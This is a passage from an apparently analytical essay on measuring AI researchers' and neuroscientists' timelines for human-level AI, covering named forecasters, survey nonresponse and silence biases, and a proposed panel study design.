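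AI researchers have long disagreed about whether brain emulation matters for their field. Müller and Bostrom asked people to choose one or more research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machines. Among respondents from the AGI conferences, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did. Algorithms discovered through computational neuroscience were more popular overall, chosen by 42% of respondents across all four groups. So researchers can think that studying the brain will help to build AI without thinking that brain emulation is necessary.

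In votes at the 2006 Dartmouth conference, forecasts about understanding the brain differed widely from forecasts about machines. The audience was mostly AI researchers, with a few theorists, so it doesn't represent neuroscientists. Of the 89 people who voted on when scientists would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, 25 chose a date within 25 years or said that scientists already did. Only nine people expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence in that time. At least 16 people therefore expected scientists to understand the brain well enough by 2031 but did not choose such an early date for machines.

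A neuroscientist today could hold the opposite combination of views, expecting human-level AI within a few years but believing that the brain will remain poorly understood for decades. Someone would have to ask neuroscientists directly about AI to find this out, because questions about memory, brain scanning or emulation can't reveal it.

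## Public statements, interviews and personal reports

Public statements about human-level AI are much more common than polls. They come with a name and a date, so anyone can compare a person's past and current predictions. But few academics publicly predict when human-level AI will arrive, and people who do often have different milestones in mind.

### Trackers of named forecasters

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how 13 named people's timelines changed between 2023 and April 2026. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI tools for research and forecasting, added its own forecast and that of the prediction site Metaculus. It included only people who had published at least two precise forecasts, with ranges of uncertainty, for roughly the same event. It defines that event as AI being able to do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than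 people, and acknowledges that this definition fits some of the 13 people's forecasts only loosely.

Only one of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, is a working academic. Most of the others work for AI companies or for organisations that study the future of AI. They include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The entry rule partly explains the mix, because most well-known people in AI either don't make specific predictions or don't revise them. For example, the rule excludes a professor who has always said that human-level AI is a long way off.

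Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. But during 2025, Amodei, the Metaculus community and several others moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

The last result leaves out people who saw no reason to revise their forecasts. The 13 people also follow the same news, and some work together, so their changes are not 13 independent pieces of evidence. It is unknown whether academics' forecasts also moved later in 2025, because AI Impacts lists no survey after December 2024.

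### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both appear on the chart, belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table subtracts the shift of about a year and a half announced in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

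| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In January 2026, neither man gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, although both were known for a scenario set in 2027. Three months later, Kokotajlo again gave it at least a 50% chance. A survey that reached him in January would have classified him differently from one in April.

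The older entries do not all refer to the same event. Kokotajlo's 2018 figure of 2070 is a guess based on a 30% chance by 2040. His November 2020 figure of 2030 was for a "point of no return", and his 2023 figure was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Forecasts can therefore change because of social influence as well as new evidence.

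Newspapers made the shifts harder to follow by confusing the most likely year with the median. If someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the next five years, her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2031, when the cumulative probability first reaches 50%. Several articles compared the group's old most likely year, 2027, with its new median, which made the delay look longer than it was; Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

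The dates then moved sharply the other way. On 5 November 2026 METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to such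 a large speed-up from AI by November.

The new headline date is for a different milestone from the one in the table. The authors gave probabilities from 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so some of them probably still thought it would take longer. In a blog post on these reactions, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that people use "timelines" for many events, from AI taking over AI research to human extinction. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

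The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Suppose a professor thinks human-level AI has a 70% chance of arriving before 2030 if nobody slows development, but also sees a 40% chance that governments or companies will delay it past that date. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. A tracker that ignores the condition would use the 70% figure and wrongly count her among those who expect human-level AI before 2030.

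Academics cannot easily check the evidence that persuaded the AI Futures Project. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from the METR report because it could help competitors. A university researcher might have given the report little weight just because outsiders can't inspect those figures.

### Demis Hassabis's two ranges

*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) transcribes two different forecasts that Hassabis gave in 2026. At Davos in January, he said AGI was 5 to 10 years away (2031 to 2036). At Stanford in the middle of the year, he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year" (2029 to 2031).

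He may have changed his mind, as other forecasters did that spring, or he may have meant different things by AGI. At Davos he defined it as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity or found a new genre of art, and with physical skills as well. The Stanford remark, as Marcus quotes it, doesn't include a definition.

If the middle of each range is his 50% date, that date moved roughly three years earlier, from about mid-2033 to 2030. Neither date is before 2030, so he would not have entered the pre-2030 group.

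Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, although he has spent most of his later career building AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, accepts the Davos definition and expects no AGI this decade. The two disagree even though both trained in the study of the mind.

### What prominent academics have said

Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, describes most academics as sceptical of company claims, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as prominent exceptions. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Both warn that advanced AI could be dangerous, but it is less clear that either expects human-level AI before 2030.

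In an April 2025 interview reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, Hinton estimated that superintelligence could arrive in 4 to 19 years, or between 2029 and 2044. Only about eight months of that range fall before 2030, so if he thought every part of it equally likely, he would have given superintelligence about a 4% chance of arriving by then. His date for human-level AI could be earlier, because superintelligence is a higher standard.

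Hinton also spoke at the Sana AI Summit in New York in mid-2026. Fortune (2026) focuses on his argument that competition between companies, like competition between groups of animals, could produce AI that is not kind. Puresource News, a less established outlet, reports that he expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and to match or surpass Einstein within 20 years. These forecasts give only the latest dates, so they reveal little about how likely he thought earlier ones were.

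In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio explained the basis for one of his early dates for human-level AI. He cited METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete had doubled every seven months. He said that extending the curve would mean human level in five years, but that it covers only one family of tasks. Over five years, that rate multiplies task length by about 380, so a system that can manage a one-hour task today would manage one that takes a person nine or ten working weeks. This would be an enormous advance, but concluding that AI could then do every kind of human work requires a further argument.

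METR published the curve in spring 2025, so five years from any later talk is 2030 or afterwards. Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) mentions only the five-year possibility in its headline, but the article reports that Bengio's range runs from AI doing most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology meets unexpected limits.

A month later Bengio questioned the idea of a single arrival date. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the idea of AGI reaching human level has become meaningless, because systems will be very weak in some ways and dangerous in others. Someone who holds this view can still believe that AI is advancing quickly, but may be unable to answer a survey that asks for a single year.

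Other academics reject the terms for different reasons. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The position paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites researchers who dispute the scientific standing of claims about AGI, and others who dispute the concepts of intelligence and generality.

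The sceptics Barfield quotes make two different claims. Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Like the AAAI survey, this concerns a method and gives no date. Kristian Kersting came closer to a forecast when he said in March 2025 that it would take computers "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence. His view may have changed since.

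At the other extreme, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. The four authors work across philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how they reach this conclusion.

They start from individual people, who are generally intelligent although none knows everything or can do every task. They infer that general intelligence requires competence across many subjects and real skill within them, but not perfection, a human-like brain or a body. They then set out three levels of evidence: ordinary literacy and conversation, expert work such as winning medals at academic olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They conclude that leading language models have reached the first two levels, which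 is enough for general intelligence, and that errors such as invented facts don't disqualify the models because people also have false memories.

The discoveries Hassabis demanded at Davos belong to the third level, so he and the four authors may disagree about the definition of AGI, not about what today's systems can do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the comment, objects that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

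Chen and his co-authors belong in the pre-2030 group under their own definition, but they give no forecast that would show whether they expect HLMI soon.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are easy to misclassify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think society's rate of change will be limited by how quickly people and organisations adapt. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

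In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described AI as "normal technology" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They now call it transformative, but part of the difference is in vocabulary, since the earlier essay counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Their newer essay gives no date for human-level AI, and their views are compatible with either an early or a late one.

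### Interviews about automating AI research

Interviews can show how people reach their views and what they feel able to say. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, three worked elsewhere in industry, two worked at nonprofits and nine were academics (three professors, one postdoctoral researcher and five PhD students).

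The interviewers asked how AI might speed up AI research and whether this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. None of their 14 main questions was about when human-level AI would arrive, so the study doesn't show what share of participants expected it before 2030. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles remained.

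One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. The student still expected AI to find much more efficient ways to train models within one or two years. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one company researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden takeoff. Views in the two groups overlapped, and only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

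Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. This was not a random sample, and the academics in it had probably thought about these questions more than most of their colleagues, although the team also looked for critics. Even a random sample of nine academics would be too small to estimate a share. If three of the nine held some view, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%.

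The sorting of opinions is also approximate. The first author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and the AI model Claude assigned participants to the categories in the charts. The team did not measure how closely a second person would have agreed.

The interviews are more useful as evidence of how willing people are to speak openly. Every participant at a leading company described regular discussions of AI improving itself, which managers encouraged. A PhD student said that raising such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work nevertheless described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A company researcher added that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, but this is an outsider's account of universities.

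Attitudes may also differ between countries. A professor from China said that people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was years away, and a PhD student contrasted European scepticism with the mood in Silicon Valley. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative because so few participants could comment on them.

### First-hand reports of a changing climate

Academics may have become less embarrassed to discuss the subject since those interviews. Field and colleagues note that ICML 2026, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, planned a workshop on AI that improves itself. The workshop does not show that attendees expected human-level AI soon, since researchers can study a possibility they consider remote.

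*What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports on an annual gathering in Berkeley. It quotes Helen Toner, who runs CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: "Long timelines aren’t what they used to be." One panel described AI agents taking over more and more of AI research during 2027. Most of the people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept that timetable.

Toner said "minimum viable superintelligence" was perhaps 5 to 10 years away, or 2031 to 2036. She defined it as AI that handles many kinds of input, works alone for long periods and keeps learning. Her date for human-level AI could be earlier. Pariser adds that many people at the conference had shorter timelines than hers.

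The conference drew a few hundred AI researchers, company leaders, activists, funders, politicians and journalists, so academics were only part of the audience. Much of it was held under a rule against naming speakers, and Pariser stresses that he saw only a small part of the event. Mother Jones describes the wider community of people worried about extreme AI risks as a small world whose premises are still disputed.

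A conference can be full of people with short timelines even if they are a small share of the field. Perhaps 15,000 of the researchers AI Impacts e-mailed for its latest survey were eligible to take part. If only 10% of them expected human-level AI before 2030, that would be 1,500 people, enough to fill the Berkeley conference several times over. The conference might look the same whether the share was 10% or 50%.

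Pariser's report is therefore good evidence that people in one well-connected circle spoke openly about short timelines in autumn 2026, but it is almost no evidence about the share of academics who hold them. A report from a university department would have the same limitation. If a professor said that colleagues who used to laugh at short timelines now discussed them over lunch, that would show the department had become more tolerant of the idea, but every member might still expect human-level AI after 2040.

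None of these accounts comes from a neuroscience laboratory. The former neuroscience worker on LessWrong explained a personal choice to keep quiet about the reasoning behind a short timeline, not what colleagues would have thought. Hassabis and Marcus have backgrounds in the study of the brain or mind, but they are public figures in the AI debate, and their statements don't show what working neuroscientists believe about AI or would be willing to say at a lab meeting.

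## Who speaks, who answers and who leaves

A gathering like the one in Berkeley attracts people who want to talk about AI arriving soon. Academics who expect human-level AI in the 2050s, or who have never thought about the date, may see no reason to speak up. Public debate could therefore make short timelines look more common than they are. Surveys and job moves can mislead in similar ways, because people with one view may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire or leave their university.

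### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why people publish early dates for human-level AI more often than late ones. People tend to state a belief when they think others don't share it, which favours surprising predictions, including some very distant ones. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years is also likely to worry about it more, and so talk about it more, than someone who expects it in a hundred. Publishers probably also prefer books with more worrying predictions.

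Some people with long timelines have no occasion to state them. AI Impacts imagines ten writers who each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others leave it out. A reader who collected the predictions would find only dates before 2050, although half the writers expected a later one.

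Record-keeping can add to the imbalance. The entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor once bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that none would pass for a human in conversation. An early version of a well-known collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a forecast but not Kapor's.

People with long timelines may also not want to argue. Tsvi, a writer who works on reducing the risk of human extinction, puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 1% or less. He explains in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that he speaks up because he thinks people who share his aim put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. A chemist or a roboticist with the same timeline has no such motive. Tsvi adds that he disagrees with someone who gives a 10% chance by 2030, but that they would struggle to find anything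 to discuss. He expects a real argument only when the other person's estimate is around 25%. He has also found that people who are confident of short timelines mostly don't explain their reasoning when he asks.

Many researchers aren't interested in AI timelines. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. If these are the people who talk about it, their opinions could differ a lot from those of the field. Even if half of them expected it before 2030, that half would be less than 4% of respondents.

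Company leaders have a financial reason to publicise their predictions, as Kristian Kersting suggested in the Fortune article. Professors who doubt those predictions have no comparable investment to defend. Still, some prominent sceptics, such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, speak out often.

Academics with short timelines have had reasons to keep quiet too. The Next Web's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* (2021) describes researchers mocking people who promoted AGI. One researcher tweeted that she had "yet to come across work on AGI that I can take seriously". Nearly four years later, the PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed still described the risk of looking like a crackpot.

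A company head or popular author may gain from predicting an early date, while a doctoral student in a sceptical department may lose by doing so. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated, very roughly, that the median prediction in public statements was less than a decade earlier than in surveys. But the comparison uses an old collection of predictions, and the people who made public statements may have differed from survey respondents in other ways, so it can't show which group of academics is quieter today.

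### The visible share

Simple algebra shows how much difference silence can make. Suppose there are N academics and a share q of them hold short timelines, meaning that they belong to the pre-2030 group. A fraction s of the other academics speak publicly about when human-level AI will arrive. Academics with short timelines are r times as likely to speak. The numbers of speakers are then

- with short timelines: N × q × r × s
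- with longer timelines: N × (1 − q) × s

The visible share is the first number divided by the sum of the two. N and s appear in every term, so they cancel:

visible share = qr / (qr + 1 − q)

The table shows the result when 10% of academics hold short timelines.

| How often people with short timelines speak, compared with others | r | Visible share |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 0.5 | 5% |
| Equally often | 1 | 10% |
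| Five times as often | 5 | 36% |

If academics with short timelines went from being half as talkative as their colleagues to being five times as talkative, their visible share would grow almost sevenfold (from 5.3% to 35.7%) without anyone changing their mind. If both groups spoke twice as much, there would be twice as many articles and panels, but the visible share would stay at 10% because s cancels.

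The formula is easier to use with odds, the number of people who hold a view divided by the number who don't. The visible odds are r times the true odds. In the example the true odds are 1 to 9, so when r is 5 the visible odds are 5 to 9, a visible share of 36%.

The move from 5.3% to 35.7% is a tenfold increase in the odds. A tenfold increase in r would produce it, but so would a large change in opinion. If academics with short timelines remained half as talkative as the rest, their true share would have to rise from 10% to about 53% to have the same effect. Somebody who only counts public statements can't tell whether these academics have become more talkative or about half the field now expects human-level AI before 2030.

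The ratio r covers every step between holding a view and reaching an audience. If academics with short timelines speak twice as often as other academics, and journalists are two and a half times as likely to quote them when they do, then r is 5. A sceptic who writes a careful blog post that nobody shares counts as silent in this calculation.

### What academics think their colleagues believe

Two theories describe how what people believe others think affects what they say. In the 1970s the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people watch which opinions are gaining ground, and keep quiet when they think theirs is losing because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look rarer, which silences more people. She called this the spiral of silence.

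Some people go further and publicly support a view they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. Suppose a professor privately expects human-level AI by 2029. In a spiral of silence, she says nothing when her colleagues call the idea absurd. If she falsifies her preference, she agrees with them and looks like another sceptic. Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. Once enough people admit what they think, many others find it safe to do the same. A department could therefore appear to change its mind within a year, even though most of the apparent converts already held the view.

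The evidence for the spiral of silence is modest. In 2018 Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it.

Both theories allow for people being wrong about what others think, and a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, shows that they can be. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the survey, which ran in May and June 2022. It asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements, then asked them to predict what percentage of the field would agree with each one. The analysis covers 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 73% of whom worked at universities.

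Respondents' largest error concerned scaling. They predicted on average that 47% would agree that existing techniques, given the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, but only 17% agreed. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling may not have reflected what the field believed.

The visible-share formula gives a sense of how lopsided that discussion might have been. Suppose respondents based their guesses on what they heard, so that 47% was the visible share and 17% the true one. Then r is the visible odds divided by the true odds:

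r = (0.47 / 0.53) / (0.17 / 0.83) = 4.3

Supporters of scaling would have had to be about four times as likely to be heard as everyone else. This figure is probably too high, because people who have no idea what others think tend to guess near the middle. Respondents' predictions also varied widely.

The most confident respondents were the least accurate. The 5% who were completely confident in their predictions were wrong by an average of 20.9 percentage points. Those who were only slightly confident did best, but were still wrong by 18.5 points.

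Researchers can also underestimate how many critics their field has. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents had predicted. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who doubt the field's standards may be less likely to say so in public, or that others see those who do as unrepresentative.

On AGI, however, respondents predicted their colleagues' views fairly well. About 58% agreed that understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Respondents expected a similar split, which suggests that NLP researchers knew they were divided on AGI six months before ChatGPT's release.

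None of these questions asked for a date, and Michael's team deliberately left AGI undefined, so the survey can't show whether researchers misjudged how many of their colleagues had short timelines. The sample was also skewed. About 5% of eligible researchers took part. Of these respondents, 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association. If supporters of scaling were less likely to take part, some of the 30-point error would come from the sample rather than from mistaken guesses.

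The AI Impacts question about how much respondents disagree with the typical AI researcher can't settle the matter either, because it measures the size of the perceived disagreement but not its direction. A researcher who answers "a lot" might think colleagues' dates are too early or too late.

Impressions of what others think can change people's beliefs as well as what they say. Abram, who argued for short timelines in the debate with Tsvi, admits that his views depend heavily on whom he last talked to. Sometimes he expects superintelligence in under ten years, and sometimes he expects it to take decades. He gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at the start of the debate and nearer 30% at the end, so a single exchange could have taken him out of the pre-2030 group. If many academics are like him, and the share who appear to expect human-level AI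 before 2030 starts out too high, the actual share could gradually rise to match it.

### A donation experiment

Researchers need to ask the same question in private and in public to separate what people believe from what they are willing to reveal. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin did this on another controversial subject in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020).

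Two weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, researchers recruited 458 people online in eight states that Donald Trump was almost certain to win. They told a random half that a forecast gave Trump a 100% chance of winning their state. Then they asked all the participants whether to donate on their behalf to an organisation that campaigns against immigration. They told some that the choice was completely anonymous, and the others that a member of the research team might contact them personally to go over their answers. The table shows how many agreed to the donation.

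| | Private choice | Possible contact |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about the forecast | 54% | 34% |
| Told about the forecast | 47% | 46% |

Among people who had not seen the forecast, the prospect of talking to a researcher cut donations by 20 percentage points. The gap almost disappeared among those who had seen it. The forecast raised public support by 12 points but did not raise private support, which was slightly lower. With only a little over 100 people in each group, that drop could easily be chance. After learning that the candidate was popular where they lived, participants were more willing to express a view that many already held.

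News that respected scientists expect human-level AI soon could affect academics in the same way. A PhD student who reads that a Nobel laureate gives early dates may start to mention her own early estimate at seminars. The number of people who say "before 2030" aloud would then rise, but an anonymous questionnaire would show no change.

The effect may be larger or smaller among academics forecasting AI. Someone who supports an anti-immigration group can lose friends, whereas an academic who makes an unusual forecast about technology might lose only some respect. But a call from a stranger exposes someone much less than a remark in front of a head of department. No published experiment appears to have offered researchers the same choice about AI timelines.

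### Who answers a survey

An anonymous survey removes most of the reasons to hide an opinion, and AI Impacts argues that it also avoids much of the bias in public statements. People don't need a striking claim to take part, they usually decide whether to answer before seeing the questions, and answering takes far less effort than writing a book. However, a survey still includes only the people who choose to reply.

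The visible-share formula also applies to survey replies if r is the ratio of the two groups' response rates, as in the earlier estimate for the Cybernews poll. Suppose a team invites 10,000 academics, of whom 1,000 hold short timelines. If 12% of those 1,000 reply and 9% of the others do, the team receives 120 replies from the first group and 810 from the second. It would report a share of 120/930, or 12.9%, when the true share is 10%. Inviting ten times as many people would reduce the margin of error but leave this bias unchanged.

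Like a wording effect, this error would barely distort the trend if it stayed the same in every round. But suppose both groups replied at a rate of 9% in the first round and the difference appeared only in the second. The reported share would rise from 10% to 12.9% with no change in opinion. The overall response rate would rise only from 9% to 9.3%, which is too small a change to reveal the problem.

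A low response rate leaves a lot of room for nonresponse bias. About 15% of the researchers contacted took the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and roughly 15% of those who answered may have expected HLMI before 2030. The true share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from about 2%, if none of the people who didn't answer expected it, to 87%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires evidence about the people who didn't answer.

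Grace and colleagues took several steps to make the decision to reply depend less on people's opinions. The invitation described the subject vaguely, as the future of AI progress. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another, each with 5% of the addresses. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes. Payment gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer, which should bring r closer to 1.

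They also looked for signs of bias afterwards. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Of the rest, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Few people can have quit because particular questions annoyed them, though some of the 492 may have quit in annoyance on the opening pages.

The most informative check compared respondents with non-respondents and showed that industry staff were under-represented. The table lists the other main differences and whether each trait was linked to the date people gave for HLMI.

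| Group | How well represented among respondents | Link with HLMI date |
|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% as common as among non-respondents | None reported |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | None reported |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as average | Not significant |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as average | Those with first degrees from Asia gave dates 11 years earlier |

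The lower response rate among people who studied in Asia matters most, because they expect HLMI earlier, so the published 50% date is too late. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose HLMI answers could be sorted by region. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share was about 46%. With an 11-year difference between the groups' forecasts, adding those seven percentage points would make the 50% date less than a year earlier.

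The missing industry staff are harder to assess. The comparisons by citation count and time in the field used only 208 to 229 people, and a comparison by employer with so few people could easily miss a difference of several years.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers suspected a bias in the other direction, towards alarm, partly because AI Impacts had received money from organisations that support effective altruism. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and says that a few people wrote to check that interested colleagues had been invited. But she points out that invitations with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates. People who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% risk of human extinction, the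 same as everyone else.

That is a good defence of the median, but a weaker one of the pre-2030 share. Over-representing a small group barely moves a median, but it can change the pre-2030 share noticeably, because that share is itself the size of a small group. Suppose that half of the 7.6% who had thought a great deal about HLMI's arrival expected it before 2030, along with 12% of everyone else. The survey would report about 15%. If the first group had been twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 13.5%, and the median date would hardly differ.

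People may also refuse because of their opinions. Grace knows of a few cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such refusals could account for about 10% of non-respondents, although she doubts that the figure is so high. Of every 100 people invited in 2023, 85 did not answer, so at that rate 8 or 9 would have refused because of their opinions. If all of them were sceptics, and 15% of everybody else expected HLMI before 2030, the true share expecting it by then would be about 14%. If all of them expected HLMI before 2030 but refused because they disliked discussing the subject, the true share would be about 22%.

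Comparing traits such as employer and region can't reveal this kind of refusal. Suppose two professors work in the same city, started their doctorates in the same year and have equally many citations. If one replies because the subject excites her and the other deletes the e-mail because he thinks the question is silly, they look identical in the table above. The comparison detects bias only when opinion correlates with a trait the team can look up.

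A check from 2023 is also weak evidence about later rounds. Grace and colleagues observe that invitees are increasingly likely to know the survey, because earlier rounds were widely publicised and many researchers have already taken part. A vague invitation therefore hides less from them. The response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and about 10% in December 2024, although in the last round the team also contacted many people by mistake. A lower response rate doesn't prove more bias, but it leaves the views of a larger share of invitees unrecorded.

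### Who leaves the university

Even if everyone answered a survey honestly, it could give a misleading picture of how academics' views had changed, because the people who count as academics change too.

Suppose there are 1,000 academics, 100 of whom expect human-level AI before 2030. Over the next three years, 40 of the 100 leave for AI companies, while 30 of the other 900 come to share their view. Nobody moves in the other direction.

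| | People | With short timelines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| After 40 leave | 960 | 60 | 6.3% |
| After 30 change their minds | 960 | 90 | 9.4% |
| The original 1,000, wherever they now work | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

The share of academics with short timelines has fallen from 10% to 9.4%, although everyone who changed their mind moved to an earlier date. A survey of current academics would show a slight decline, while a panel that followed the original 1,000 people, including those who left academia, would show a clear rise. Both results would be accurate, because they describe different groups of people.

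In this example, 36 people would have to change their minds just to keep the share at 10%. The effect depends on how many leave. If only 5 of the 100 left for companies, the same 30 changes of mind would raise the share to 12.6%.

Hiring can offset the losses or add to them. If universities filled the 40 vacant posts with people of whom 10% held short timelines, the share would stay at 9.4%. If half the recruits did, perhaps because younger researchers had grown up with capable AI, it would reach 11%. If 200 academics with long timelines retired and were not replaced, the share would rise from 10% to 12.5% without anyone changing their mind. Retirement is unlikely to have had a large effect so far, since Grace and colleagues found no significant link between time in the field and forecasts for HLMI.

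People who expect human-level AI within a few years may be more likely to move to AI companies, whether to help build it, make it safer or share in the profits. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that, in a collection of past predictions, the median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that area.

This doesn't prove that optimists choose such jobs. People who work on AGI may know more about it, or may come to believe in it because their colleagues do. If academics adopt short timelines only after they join a company, their departures remove sceptics from universities, and the share of remaining academics who have short timelines rises slightly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to know what people believed before they moved.

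The same arithmetic applies to neuroscientists, and may affect them more. A neuroscientist who comes to think that AI will soon match the human brain has a strong reason to change fields, and a survey of neuroscientists would then miss her. Such a survey would not include Demis Hassabis today. If others took the same path, neuroscience departments could look as sceptical as ever because the people who changed their minds would have left.

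## A study that would answer the question

A survey of neuroscience departments today will miss the neuroscientists who have already left for AI companies, and a survey next year will probably miss more. The only way to avoid this is to record names before people leave, so the design below starts from a list of names. Each year, the research team asks the same few questions of everyone who has answered before and of a fresh sample from the same departments. AI researchers and neuroscientists need separate samples.

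### Whom to ask

In January 2027 the team would choose several hundred AI and neuroscience departments at random from a longer list, because the most prestigious ones may not be typical, and copy the names of academic staff and doctoral students from their websites. It would not use conference author lists, as AI Impacts does, because they include company researchers and leave out academics who publish elsewhere.

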